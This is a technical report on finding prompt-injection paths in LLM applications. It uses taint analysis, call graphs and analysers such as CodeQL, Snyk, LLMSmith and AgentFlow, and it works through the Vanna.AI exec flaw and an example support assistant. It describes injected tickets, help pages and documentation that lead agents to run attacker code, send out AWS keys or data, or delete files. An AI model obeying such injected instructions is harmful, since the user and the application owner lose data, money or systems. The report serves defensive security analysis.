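# Tracing inputs and outputs through LLM applications to find injection paths

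## What an injection path through a language model is

Many programs now send text to a large language model (LLM) and act on its output. Such a program, called an *LLM application*, builds a *prompt* from fixed instructions and material collected at run time, such as a user's question or a document from a search. The model returns text or a *tool call*, a structured output that names one of the application's functions and gives its arguments. The application may show the text to someone, send it to a database as a query, write it to a file or execute it as program code.

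In *prompt injection*, an attacker who controls part of the prompt places instructions there, which can influence the model's output. The harm depends on what the application does with that output. An *injection path* starts where attacker-controlled data enters the program, passes through at least one model call, and ends at a *privileged action*, with no effective guard along the way. A privileged action is an operation that uses the application's own authority. Finding these paths uses concepts from taint analysis, a technique for finding injection flaws in ordinary programs.

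### Taint analysis of ordinary code

These five lines of Python contain a textbook SQL injection:

```python
def order_page(request):
    order_id = request.GET["id"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_id
    rows = cursor.execute(query)
    return render(rows)
```

The second line reads a value from a web request. It is a *source* because anyone who can open the page can choose that value. An analyser attaches a mark, called *taint*, to the value and to whatever the program computes from it. The third line joins the value to a piece of SQL, so the taint spreads to the whole string, a step called *propagation*. The fourth line passes the string to the database, and this call is the *sink* because the database executes any SQL in the string. The page shows one order if the request contains a number, but an attacker can rewrite the query by sending a fragment of SQL instead.

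Pysa, an open-source analyser for Python, works from declarations of this kind. Its users mark sources and sinks and write rules about which source must not reach which sink. In the manual, Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)*, the model of SQLite's `execute` function marks the query string as a sink but not the other parameter, which holds values for the database to fill into the query. This matches the standard repair, the *parameterised query*, in which the programmer passes the order number separately and the database treats it as a value whatever it contains.

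A *sanitizer* also breaks the flow. Converting `order_id` to an integer before the third line would be enough here. But sanitizers only work for particular sinks. A function that escapes HTML makes text safe for a web page but not for a database. Pyre's manual warns that an analyser that drops all taint at such a function will miss real SQL injections.

In a large program, the source and the sink are in different functions, often in different files. *Pysa*, Facebook's account of why it built the tool of that name, describes a profile page whose code looks up a user safely, then passes the stored user number to a function that builds SQL by joining strings. Attackers can't reach this flaw until an engineer speeds up the page by loading the user and the pictures at the same time, which means passing the function the raw value from the request instead. The SQL code itself has not changed. To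 detect the new path, an analyser needs a *call graph*, whose nodes are functions and whose edges record which function may call which.

Pysa tracks data through the call graph by summarizing each function. According to Pyre's *Implementation Details*, a summary records which arguments reach a sink, which sources the function returns and which arguments pass their taint on to the return value. Pysa recomputes the summaries until none of them changes, and reports an issue wherever data from a source is passed to an argument that leads to a sink. When a function's code is unavailable, Pysa assumes that taint going in also comes out, which avoids missed flaws but causes some false alarms. False alarms are common even on conventional code. Of 330 issues that Pysa raised in proposed changes at Facebook, Facebook counted 49 as significant, 131 as real but less severe and 150 as false.

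### A model call in the middle

Suppose that the page accepts a question in plain language and leaves the SQL to a model:

```python
def report_page(request):
    question = request.GET["q"]
    prompt = "Write a SQL query that answers: " + question
    query = llm.complete(prompt)
    return render(cursor.execute(query))
```

The source and the sink are the same as before. An analyser can follow the question into the prompt and `query` into the database, but between those two points the text leaves the program. The model produces a new string, and no assignment, concatenation or function body connects it to the old one. The path therefore has two halves, one from untrusted input to the prompt and one from the model's output to the privileged action. The analyst must decide how to join them, because the model call has no dataflow summary. Parameterising the query does not help either, because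 that protects a value inside a query the programmer wrote, and here the model writes the query.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the second half of the path. Its tool, which extends Pysa, treats the model's output as the source and keeps the familiar sinks. The tool then checks whether an attacker could have influenced the prompt, and discards a finding if the prompt is entirely fixed text. The paper calls the flaw "prompt-to-anything injection" because the damage depends on the sink, which could be a shell command, a file operation or a request to an internal server.

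An injection path needs both input that an attacker can influence and a dangerous sink for the model's output. A model that writes SQL from a fixed prompt has no injection path, because no attacker can influence the prompt. A chatbot whose answers appear only on the screen of the person who typed the question lacks the dangerous sink. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), a report by the software security company JFrog, classes the chatbot's weakness as "isolated" prompt injection and uses "integrated" for a model whose output feeds command execution or decisions. However, displaying text can itself be a sink, since a browser that receives unescaped HTML from a model will run any script in it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a widely used list of LLM risks, includes this among the consequences of passing on output unchecked.

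### From a question to executed code in Vanna.AI

The same report by JFrog traces a complete path in Vanna.AI, a Python library for questioning a database in plain language. The flaw has the identifier CVE-2024-5565 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reduced to its calls, the flow looks like this:

```
ask(question)
    generate_sql(question)                       first model call, returns sql
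    run_sql(sql)                                 returns a table, df
    generate_plotly_code(question, sql, types)
        submit_prompt(messages)                  second model call
    get_plotly_figure(plotly_code, df)
        exec(plotly_code)
```

The source is the `question` argument of `ask`. The library puts it into a prompt for generating a valid SQL query, then runs the query the model returns. That is already a path to a privileged action, a kind that earlier research studied as prompt-to-SQL injection. JFrog's researchers first looked at the library because of this danger, and then noticed the charts.

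Vanna.AI draws its charts with Plotly, a graphics library, and a model writes new drawing code for each result unless the developer turns off the `visualize` setting in `ask`. The function `generate_plotly_code` builds a system message from the user's question, the SQL that the first model call produced and a description of the result's columns. It adds a fixed request for Python code and sends everything to the model through `submit_prompt`. It then extracts the code from the reply, passes it through a helper named `_sanitize_plotly_code` and returns it. Finally, `get_plotly_figure` runs the code with Python's `exec` inside the application's own process, so anyone who controls the second reply can do what the application can do.

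The question reaches the second prompt unchanged. The SQL can also bring injected text into that prompt, though less obviously. When the researchers made the first model answer in ordinary prose, the database rejected the answer with a syntax error, which provided some accidental protection. But a valid query can contain any text as a string constant, so checking SQL syntax doesn't keep injected text out of the second prompt. JFrog names the question and the SQL as the injection points. The column description is probably another, since a SQL query can choose the names of its result columns.

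Despite its name, `_sanitize_plotly_code` did not stop the researchers' code. Because a function can resemble a sanitizer without neutralising the taint, the method of He and colleagues includes a separate step in which a language model judges whether a function on the path does neutralise it. In Vanna, an effective guard would have been at the sink. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-562* (2026) records an independent report of the same flaw, which gives the missing sandbox around `exec` as the root cause. Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog with advice to developers. Vanna.AI's *Hardening Guide* tells them to run the chart code in a sandbox, or to override `generate_plotly_code` so that it returns an empty string and the library uses its default charts. Both measures address the second half of the path, from the model's output to code execution, and leave the prompts unchanged.

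It is less clear what happened to the flaw afterwards. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-561* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.5 as affected. But *CVE-2026-4511* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports an injection through `exec` in the library's legacy code up to version 2.0.2, and adds that the vendor did not respond. The later record does not describe the flow, so it may or may not concern the same path. Either way, the last affected version listed in an advisory is poor evidence that later versions removed the sink.

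The Vanna.AI path is an easy one to find. The user types the attack, and the calls from there to `exec` follow in a fixed order. He et al. ran their tool and two earlier ones, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, on 35 known vulnerabilities. All three tools found only the two records of this flaw in common, though AgentFuzz could not analyse most of the others.

### A support assistant

A slightly larger application serves as the example from here on. A shop uses an assistant to answer customers' tickets:

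```python
def handle_ticket(ticket):
    ticket.category = llm.complete(SORT_PROMPT + ticket.text)
    pages = search_help_pages(ticket.text)
    prompt = SUPPORT_PROMPT + ticket.text + pages
    call = llm.choose_tool(prompt, tools=TOOLS)
    return TOOLS[call.name](**call.arguments)
```

The first model call only sorts tickets into categories such as billing or delivery. The second call receives the ticket and help pages retrieved by a search, and it can choose among three tools. `lookup_order` takes an order number and returns the order. `run_report` takes a SQL query that the model wrote and returns the rows. `send_email` takes a recipient, a subject and a body. In normal use the assistant repeats the last two lines, adding each tool's result to the prompt, until the model returns a plain answer.

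An LLM application can realistically combine database access with the ability to send email. The Vanna team's *Vanna 2.0*, which describes the rewritten version of the library, registers a SQL tool for the model and shows developers how to add a `send_email` tool whose recipient and subject come from the model's arguments.

Two kinds of attacker can write into the assistant's prompt. A customer can type instructions into the ticket, which is *direct* prompt injection, as in the Vanna.AI case. Someone who can edit a help page can hide instructions there, which the application's search later retrieves. This is *indirect* prompt injection, and the attacker never uses the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's system will later score. David C, a technical director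 at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends judging the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

This distinction affects which attacks a guard stops. The email tool in *Vanna 2.0* checks whether the current user belongs to a group that is allowed to send email. The check stops a customer who lacks permission, but it doesn't stop a poisoned help page, because the current user is then an innocent person who has permission to send email.

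### The two weakness classes

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software flaw types, has an entry for each half of the path. *CWE-1427* covers the first half, where a product builds prompts from external data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's directives. *CWE-1426* covers the second half, where a product does not sufficiently validate what a generative model returns. In the support assistant, the line that adds `ticket.text` to the prompt falls under CWE-1427, and the line that runs the chosen tool without a check falls under CWE-1426.

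Vulnerability records follow this scheme only loosely. MITRE discourages the use of CWE-1426 for real vulnerabilities and points analysts to older classes, such as CWE-94 (code injection) for output that goes straight into an interpreter, because many cases look like ordinary injection with model output in place of the attacker's input. MITRE likens them to second-order SQL injection, in which hostile text is stored in a database and takes effect when a later query uses it. He et al., however, treat CWE-1426 as the category made for their pattern. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) lists the Vanna.AI flaw under CWE-94, whereas MITRE's page on prompting describes a matching case as a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-94. A search for only CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 will therefore miss many known cases. Indirect injection also fits the scheme poorly, since MITRE advises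 that a prompt built from an untrustworthy third-party source may have a different root cause.

MITRE and David C also disagree about the first half. MITRE rates sanitizing user input as highly effective against CWE-1427. This is plausible in its worked example, where the program expects two weakness numbers and rejects anything in another format. David C argues that filters for known attack phrases fail because an attacker can rephrase without limit. His argument is stronger than MITRE's for free text such as a customer's ticket, which has no fixed format to check.

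Tracing an injection path through a language model differs from tracing a conventional injection in four ways that affect every later step. The model is opaque, so inspecting code won't show which parts of a prompt influenced which parts of the output. The model also chooses tool calls at run time. The last line of `handle_ticket` doesn't mention any of the three tools, so an analyser that reads only the code may find no edge from there to `send_email`. Escaping is unreliable because a model processes both instructions and data as a sequence of tokens, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix comparable to the parameterised query. The same input can also produce a harmful tool call in one run and a harmless answer in the next, so MITRE advises testers to repeat each case several times and to test again whenever the model changes.

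## Listing the untrusted inputs and the privileged actions

An analyser for web applications comes with ready-made lists, in which web requests are sources and database and shell calls are sinks, whatever the program is for. An LLM application needs more than these lists. Its prompt may contain text that did not arrive in a web request, such as a help page or the result of an earlier tool call, and some of its tools may be functions that exist in no other program. The analyst therefore writes an inventory before tracing anything:

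1. Find every model call and list each piece of text that goes into it, including earlier messages and the descriptions of the tools.
2. Follow each piece back to the place where the program reads it, and record who can write there.
3. Record the role under which the text enters the prompt.
4. List every function that the model can choose as a tool, and every place where the code uses the model's text.
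5. For each of these actions, record which arguments the model supplies and what an attacker could do by choosing them.

### Who can write each input

Strangers as well as users can write the text that an application reads, because the application may fetch text from outside sources. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), which summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security, describes a demonstration of an attack that required no access to the coding assistant it targeted. The assistant read a documentation page that contained hidden instructions, then sent code snippets and AWS key data to an outside address.

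Results from other tools can also contain untrusted text. A database query returns text from whoever filled in the records, so a product review can enter the prompt through a sales report. Text in stored memory may come from someone who used the application weeks earlier. The Center for Internet Security warns that injected text in a database can persist across user sessions. It cites Morris II, a worm that entered an email assistant's document store through a malicious message. The assistant then wrote new emails that contained the same prompt.

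Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. The application sends the model a short description of each tool so the model can choose between them. If the tools come from an MCP server (a program that offers tools to AI applications over the Model Context Protocol), the server's author writes the descriptions. An application can also accidentally let users write part of its own tool descriptions. GitHub's *System prompt injection* gives an example in which the code appends a topic from the web request to the description of a lookup tool.

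The developers' own instructions normally count as trusted in an inventory, but this depends on who can change them before a release. In July 2025, an update to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code included a prompt that told the agent to delete files and terminate AWS servers. AWS issued a patch two days later.

Chat interfaces divide a prompt into messages labelled by *role*. A system message holds the developer's instructions, a user message holds what the user typed, and a tool result holds what a tool returned. The programmer chooses which text goes under each role, so the role doesn't identify who wrote the text, and a system message can easily contain a stranger's words. GitHub recommends moving user input out of system messages so that the model treats it as user content instead of a trusted instruction. That may make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction,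 but the text still reaches the model, so it stays in the inventory.

### Interpreters and ordinary actions

Privileged actions differ in how an argument does harm. Some are *interpreters*, such as shells, Python's `eval`, SQL databases and template engines, which parse their argument as a language. An attacker exploits their syntax by supplying text that they will execute.

Hair (2024), in *An investigation into code injection vulnerabilities caused by generative AI*, scanned more than 4,000 Python repositories that use common LLM interfaces. A common fault was using `eval` to parse a reply that the programmer expected to be JSON. If an injected prompt makes the model return Python code instead, `eval` runs it. Replacing `eval` with `json.loads`, which parses JSON without executing anything, removes the sink. Other programs ran generated code on purpose, as Vanna.AI does for its charts.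 These are harder to fix because they need the interpreter.

Other actions, such as sending an email, issuing a refund or looking up an order, can do harm even when their arguments are well formed. This report calls these *ordinary actions*. An attacker's email address is a valid address, and a refund of 400 pounds on order 1182 is a valid refund, so escaping leaves both unchanged and a format check accepts both. The harm depends on whether the person who chose the value had the right to choose it. In the coding assistant demonstration, the stolen data went to a service on the product's default list of permitted destinations, so even a check against that list would have let it through. Some ordinary actions take no arguments at all. For example, a tool that cancels the current subscription can do harm as soon as the model selects it.

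One action can belong to both groups. When an application sends an HTML email, the recipient is an ordinary value, but a mail program will parse the body.

Sink lists made for web bugs mostly contain interpreters. GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python* shows the range of checks in CodeQL, GitHub's engine for searching code for flaw patterns. They cover SQL, LDAP and XPath queries, shell commands, templates and evaluated code. A few cover resources the attacker picks, such as file paths and the servers that requests go to. None covers refunds or similar actions. One has "email" in its identifier, but GitHub classes it as cross-site scripting, which concerns markup in the message, not who receives it.

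One reason for the gap is that a shared list can only include functions that many programs use, such as `cursor.execute`, which does the same thing everywhere. It can't include `issue_refund`, which exists only in one shop's code. CodeQL has a generic query for untrusted data passed to external interfaces, but it would not distinguish the refund call from the many harmless ones.

The other reason is that the flow is usually legitimate. In a conventional web shop, customers are supposed to choose which order to refund. The request supplies the order number, and the code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. An analyser that reported every such flow would raise mostly false alarms. But once a model fills in the order number, the author of a help page may have chosen it, while the ownership check still uses the customer's login. The analyst has to add these functions to the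 sink list by hand, and the list of registered tools is the best place to start.

### The inventory for the support assistant

The support assistant joins the ticket and the help pages directly to its instructions, so these texts have no role of their own.

| Input | Who can write it | How it enters a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| `SORT_PROMPT` and `SUPPORT_PROMPT` | The shop's developers | As the instructions |
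| `ticket.text` | Any customer | In the same string as the instructions, in both calls |
| `pages` | Anyone who can edit a help page | In the same string as the instructions, in the second call |
| Descriptions in `TOOLS` | The shop's developers | Alongside the second prompt |
| Result of `lookup_order` | Staff, and customers through fields such as delivery notes | As a tool result, in the next round |
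| Result of `run_report` | Anyone whose text is in the database | As a tool result, in the next round |
| Result of `send_email` | The mail system, and perhaps the recipient's server through an error message | As a tool result, in the next round |

The program's privileged actions include storing the category from the first model call and showing someone the final answer, neither of which is a tool call.

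| Action | What the model supplies | Kind | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_report` | A complete SQL query | Interpreter | Read, and perhaps change, anything the application's database account can reach |
| `lookup_order` | An order number | Ordinary | Read another customer's order |
| `send_email` | Recipient, subject and body | Ordinary, and an interpreter if the body is HTML | Send data out, or write to people in the shop's name |
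| Storing `ticket.category` | A category | Ordinary | Send a ticket to the wrong team |
| Showing the final answer | Text | Interpreter if the page inserts it as HTML | Run a script in the reader's browser |

An attacker could combine rows by having the result of `run_report` mailed out through `send_email`. The category is also worth tracking because a customer can influence it through the ticket. No prompt in this program includes it, but it would become an untrusted input if a developer later added it to one.

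### Two common mistakes

The easiest mistake to make in the first table is marking `pages` as trusted, because the shop owns the help pages and hosts them on its own server, and `search_help_pages` looks like an internal function. If customers can suggest corrections or leave comments, and the search index includes them, a customer can plant text that enters the prompt with someone else's ticket. Inspecting tickets won't reveal this attack.

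Help Net Security reports that in the GeminiJack attack, attackers placed instructions in company data such as Google Docs and calendar entries, and that a later search retrieved them and caused data to be sent to an outside server.

The rules in LLMArmor, a small scanner, treat the retrieval step, not the web request, as the source of untrusted input in applications that retrieve documents. An analyst can apply this by checking who can write to each indexed collection. If staff and customers both write to one collection, everything retrieved from it is untrusted.

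The opposite mistake is to mark every function parameter as attacker-controlled. Suppose that the shop adds this tool:

```python
@tool
def email_me_a_copy(body, session):
    send_email(session.user.address, "Your copy", body)
```

The model supplies `body`, but the application supplies `session` from the login. If the analyst marks both as tainted, the analyser will wrongly report that an attacker can choose the recipient. Marking the parameters of `send_email` is worse, because the analyser will then also report a nightly job that sends fixed reminders and involves no model. The analyst should mark only the values that come from the model, at the point where they enter the tool. LLMArmor's advice to treat the parameters of tool functions as tainted is right for `body`, but it is too broad because it also covers `session`.

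The code that will call a library's public functions does not exist yet, so an analyst has to use each parameter's purpose to judge whether it is an untrusted input. It is reasonable to treat the `question` argument of Vanna.AI's `ask` as untrusted because the library exists to take questions from users. A CodeQL query for Python applies the same principle to shell commands that a library builds from its input.

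### What shipped analysers cover

CodeQL covers the half of the path that leads to the prompt. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 (2026-02-05)* (2026) introduced an experimental Python query, `py/prompt-injection`, that supports the `openai` and `agents` libraries. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) added `js/system-prompt-injection` for JavaScript and TypeScript. The JavaScript query is in the default set, and GitHub rates its severity 7.8 out of 10 and its precision high. For comparison, GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* gives the Python query for SQL injection a severity of 8.8 and the same precision. GitHub assigns these ratings, and they don't replace a measured rate of false alarms.

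The JavaScript query reports user-controlled data that reaches a system prompt, a developer prompt or a tool description. CodeQL recognises these prompts in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google SDKs. The query doesn't trace the data any further, so an alert doesn't establish whether the model has any tools or where its output goes.

A clean result is also weak evidence. GitHub recommends fixing a reported flaw by moving the data into a user message or checking it against a fixed list of permitted values. If the support assistant were written in JavaScript and put the ticket in a user message, the query would report nothing, yet the customer could still influence the SQL that goes to `run_report`. The same release reclassified the prompt of OpenAI's older completions interface as a user prompt, because that interface takes a single string without roles. The assistant's sorting call has this form.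 The narrow scope is practical because nearly every chatbot puts user text in user messages on purpose, and a query that reported all of them would be noisy.

Python coverage has moved more slowly. In June 2026, BazookaMusic (2026), in *[WIP] Prompt injection detection for python*, drafted a replacement that separates system prompts from user prompts, as the JavaScript version does. GitHub's coverage list still has only `py/prompt-injection` under CWE-1427. The announcement of CodeQL 2.26.4, which GitHub (2026) published on 3 September, includes no change to the prompt queries. However, taint in Python now passes through `list.extend` and `list.insert`, which could help these queries because programs often keep a conversation as a list of messages.

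Snyk (2024) announced on 25 June 2024 that Snyk Code, its commercial analyser, would treat data returned by LLM libraries as a taint source, including libraries from OpenAI, HuggingFace, Anthropic and Google. Cupovic, in *Snyk Code Improvements*, adds that this applies to the existing taint rules in all supported languages, and that customers can ask for the full list of libraries. Neither announcement gives a severity or precision rating for the new sources.

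Because Snyk Code reuses its existing sinks, it can report model output that reaches a shell command or a web page. It reports this output whether the prompt is fixed or contains user input, so the analyst has to trace the prompt separately to tell which findings are real injection paths.

CodeQL reports paths that end at a model call, and Snyk reports paths that begin at one. After running both on the same code, an analyst can join findings by hand where they share a model call, but many Snyk findings will have no matching CodeQL finding because CodeQL defines prompt sinks narrowly.

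Several newer tools cover both untrusted inputs and privileged actions. Green and Shah, in *Detect vulnerabilities in LLM applications with Datadog’s AI-native SAST*, describe an analyser that uses language models to examine code in six languages. It traces untrusted input to the model call, and separately checks for unvalidated model output and for agents with unrestricted tools. The last check matters for ordinary actions because it examines what the agent may do, not the syntax of an argument. But Datadog lists these as three different risks, so one injection path could appear as three findings. LLMSafe, an early open-source scanner for Python, treats both user input and model output as sources and traces them to shells, SQL and outgoing requests. Its description does not show that it connects a user's input to the output of the model call that received it.

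GitHub's preview of a scanner for AI applications comes closest. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub tratta gli agenti AI come software vulnerabile* reports that it looks for paths by which untrusted information can reach a model that has access to tools, data or company services. It also looks for agents with more power than their task needs. The scanner uses language models to read the code changes in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. Its findings do not block the change, and it skips pull requests from forks, which are separate copies of the project. Such an alert links the untrusted input to the model's powers, but does not trace it to a particular argument of a particular tool.

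GitHub also runs a more general AI scan alongside CodeQL. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that this scan looks for flaws in business logic, which could include a badly guarded refund. GitHub lists the findings from both scans together and suppresses duplicates, but this does not connect a finding that ends at a prompt to one that begins at the model's output.

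None of these vendors documents a finding that traces an untrusted input through a specific model call to a specific privileged action. The research tool from He and colleagues traces the whole path, but only for the familiar kinds of sink. For the support assistant, the analyst still has to supply `send_email` and `lookup_order` as sinks and `search_help_pages` as a source.

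## Building the call graph when the framework hides the calls

The inventory lists `send_email` as a privileged action, but the analyst needs a call graph to establish whether the model can reach it. Building one is straightforward where the calling code names the function it calls. Many LLM applications, however, use libraries called agent frameworks to connect a model to its tools. The developer hands functions to the framework, which calls them later, so the application's own code often doesn't call them by name.

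### Calls that the application never writes

Here is part of the support assistant rewritten in the style of the OpenAI Agents SDK, one such framework. The email tool now belongs to a second *agent* (a model with its instructions and tools).

```python
@function_tool
def send_email(recipient, subject, body):
    mail_server.send(recipient, subject, body)

mail_agent = Agent(name="Mail", instructions=MAIL_PROMPT,
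                   tools=[send_email])
support_agent = Agent(name="Support", instructions=SUPPORT_PROMPT,
                      tools=[lookup_order, run_report],
                      handoffs=[handoff(agent=mail_agent)])

result = await Runner.run(support_agent, ticket.text)
```

No line here calls `send_email` or starts the mail agent. The `@function_tool` decorator registers `send_email` as a tool, the `tools` argument offers it to the mail agent, and the framework calls it if the model returns a matching tool call. The `handoffs` argument lets the support agent pass the conversation to the mail agent, depending on the model's output. An analyser that follows only explicit calls reaches `Runner.run` and then leaves the application's code.

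Inheritance can also hide a call. In some frameworks, the developer writes a tool as a class with a `_run` method, and the framework calls `_run` on whichever tool object the model selects. When the developer passes a function as an argument, known as a *callback*, the receiving code calls it by the parameter's name. If the application reads its list of tools from a configuration file, even the registration is missing from the code.

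General call-graph tools handle some of these cases. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a call-graph generator for Python that works in two steps. It first records every assignment between the program's names, including the implicit assignment of an argument to a parameter. Then, at each call, it looks up which functions the called name could refer to. In the paper's example, a program passes `encrypt` to the `func` parameter of the method `apply` in one place and `decrypt` in another, so PyCG adds edges from `apply` to both. It also resolves methods through a class hierarchy in the order Python uses.

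About 99.2% of the edges in PyCG's graphs were real on average (precision), but the graphs included only about 69.9% of the real edges (recall). *DyPyBench* (2024) compared PyCG's graphs with calls recorded while programs ran. Methods of built-in types, such as `strip` on a string, made up 59% of the functions missing from PyCG's graphs. These gaps matter little here, since calling `strip` doesn't lead to an email being sent. The graphs also lacked calls through `super`, which runs a parent class's version of a method, and that omission can matter in a framework built on inheritance.

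Calls that cross from the application into the framework are harder to trace. PyCG's prototype analyses only modules inside the package's own namespace. When it doesn't have a function's source, it adds an edge to the function but none leading out of it, so its graph of the example would stop at `Runner.run`. Adding the framework's source would help only partly, because the framework selects the tool by a name the model supplies.

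Better type inference won't supply that name. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) presents a later tool, JARVIS, and reports 84% better precision than PyCG and at least 20% better recall. PyCG's precision was 99.2% in its own evaluation, which leaves no room for an 84% gain, so it must have done far worse in the comparison with JARVIS. Published accuracy figures for call graphs evidently depend heavily on which programs are tested and how much library code the graph has to cover.

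### The edge from the model call to the tools

The original support assistant uses no framework, but it has the same gap. It keeps its tools in a dictionary and ends with a *dispatcher*, a line that runs whichever tool the model names:

```python
TOOLS = {"lookup_order": lookup_order,
         "run_report": run_report,
         "send_email": send_email}
...
return TOOLS[call.name](**call.arguments)
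```

PyCG treats a dictionary lookup such as `TOOLS["send_email"]` like an attribute access, `TOOLS.send_email`, and can resolve it because the key is in the code. `call.name` is a string from the model's reply, so there is no key to look up. The calls from `handle_ticket` then look like this:

```
handle_ticket -> llm.complete
handle_ticket -> search_help_pages
handle_ticket -> llm.choose_tool
handle_ticket -> ?                      TOOLS[call.name]
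```

Every path from the ticket to the database or the mail server runs through the last line, so the analyser reports none of them.

The usual fix is to add an edge from the model call to every tool the program offers it, without trying to predict which one the model will choose. `llm.choose_tool` gets edges to `lookup_order`, `run_report` and `send_email`. `handle_ticket` is the function that actually calls the tool, but the new edges record that the model's output selects the tool and fills in its arguments. The sorting call, `llm.complete`, gets no such edges because the program offers it no tools. An analyser that connected every model call to every tool would add three false edges here.

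Even the careful version produces false paths. Suppose that the shop gives its own staff more tools than its customers:

```python
tools = STAFF_TOOLS if user.is_staff else CUSTOMER_TOOLS
```

Like many analysers, PyCG ignores conditions and assumes that either branch may run. The repaired graph therefore contains a path from a customer's ticket to a refund tool that only staff can use. The analyst can dismiss this path after reading the condition. If the condition tested `ticket.category` instead, the path would be real, because the customer can influence the category through the first model call.

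The number of paths also grows quickly when the program feeds each tool's result back into the prompt, since any tool can then follow any other. Three tools allow nine sequences of two calls, and twenty tools allow 400. *AgentRaft* (2026), which looks for agents that expose more data than a task needs, reduces such a graph in two stages. Static analysis first connects tools with compatible types. A language model then removes connections that make no sense, such as one between `read_email` and `read_file`. This filter is risky when looking for injection paths, because a connection that makes no sense in normal use may still be part of an attack. For example, an attacker who writes the email can include a file name and an instruction to open the file.

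### Searching backwards from `exec`

A backward search avoids building the whole graph. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, used one to look for remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. They ran this search on the frameworks themselves and tested applications built on them separately. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts at the sink:

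1. Take a function that executes code, such as `exec`, `eval` or `subprocess.run`, as the current function.
2. Search the codebase for files whose text contains that function's name.
3. Run PyCG on those files only, and look in the resulting graphs for a caller.
4. Add the caller to the chain and make it the current function.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the chain reaches a function that application developers call directly, or until there is no caller.

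In LangChain, a popular framework, the search for `exec` leads to a file named `tool.py`. PyCG's graph shows that the method `PythonAstREPLTool._run` calls `exec`. The next round looks for callers of `_run`. `AgentExecutor` runs the tool implicitly while carrying out the model's instructions, so an ordinary search would miss the call.

LLMSmith has a rule for this case. It checks whether the current function is a method of a class and, if so, builds the inheritance graph around that class. It then looks for places where the program creates an object of a parent or child class, and continues the search from the function that contains such a place. For `_run`, that function is `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which loads the tool and returns an agent to the developer. Since developers call it directly, the chain is complete:

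```
create_pandas_dataframe_agent(...)    creates the tool and the agent
    PythonAstREPLTool._run(...)       AgentExecutor calls this at run time
        exec(...)
```

The top link in this chain records which code created an object, not which code called a function. This substitution is reasonable because developers rarely write code to create a tool unless they intend an agent to run it. However, it would produce a false chain for a tool that the program creates but never uses.

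LLMSmith found 51 chains in 11 frameworks. Liu and colleagues report a total time of about 20 seconds, but their times for individual frameworks add up to 44 seconds, more than half of it for MetaGPT. PyCG on its own found 13 chains. It reached the one-hour limit on four frameworks, including LangChain, which has more than 1,600 Python files. After a day, it still had no result for LangChain or LlamaIndex.

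The timeouts explain most, but not all, of the difference. On the seven frameworks that PyCG finished, it found 13 chains and LLMSmith found 27. Both tools found the single chain in Vanna.AI, whose calls from `ask` to `exec` are all explicit.

The evidence on implicit calls is thin. Liu and colleagues counted eight in the 51 chains, and LLMSmith resolved six. In the other two, the function did not belong to a class, so the inheritance rule had no object to match. The search would fail in the same way on the support assistant. Starting from `send_email`, LLMSmith would find the name in the `TOOLS` dictionary, but no caller there and no class to trace. The count also leaves out implicit calls in any chains the researchers missed.

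Liu and colleagues report two false-positive rates for the same 51 chains. The first is 2.0%, because one chain was wrong. They attribute such errors to functions that share a name after renaming, which misleads a text-based search. The second is 13.7%, which counts the seven chains they could not use to run arbitrary code. Besides mistaken names, the causes were sinks whose arguments an attacker could not control and frameworks that isolate the code. Auto-GPT, for example, runs generated Python in a Docker container.

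These rates differ because LLMSmith traces calls but doesn't analyse the data passed through them. It can establish that a developer-facing function leads to `exec`, but not that a user's text reaches it. The researchers checked this by hand, which was practical because the chains were few and mostly short. The average length in each framework was between two and six functions, and the longest chain had twelve.

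### Reading the framework's declarations

LLMSmith recovers a hidden call from the point where the program creates an object. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, go further and give the analyser a model of what each framework's declarations mean. Their tool, AgentFlow, reads a line such as `tools=[send_email]` as a statement that the agent may call `send_email`. It puts the results into an *Agent Dependency Graph*, whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (such as tools and MCP servers), memory, and control policies such as a required approval. Three sets of edges connect the same nodes:

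| Edges | What they record | In the two-agent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Component dependency | Which parts the developer has attached to an agent, and which policies apply | The mail agent has `send_email` |
| Control flow | Which tool an agent may run, and which agent it may hand over to | Support agent to mail agent to `send_email` |
| Data flow | How information may move through prompts, messages, tool arguments and results, and memory | Ticket to support agent to mail agent to the arguments of `send_email` |

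AgentFlow builds the graph in three stages. The first recognises constructs such as `@function_tool`, `Agent` and `handoff`, and traces each name back to its definition. If the developer had written `tools=mail_tools`, with the list defined in another file, this step would be needed to get from the variable to the function. AgentFlow then writes down simple facts. For the assistant they would include these:

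```
BindTool(Mail, send_email)
Call(Mail, send_email)
ToolCallArg(Mail, send_email)
Transfer(Support, Mail)
InterAgentMsg(Support, Mail)
```

The second stage uses the facts about a single agent. `Call` becomes the edge from the agent to its tool, and `ToolCallArg` records that the agent's text may enter the tool's arguments. The third stage connects the agents. `Transfer` becomes a control edge, and `InterAgentMsg` becomes a data edge. If two agents share a memory, AgentFlow draws one edge from the writer to the memory and another from the memory to the reader. The graph contains everything the declarations permit, because AgentFlow doesn't try to predict what the model will do.

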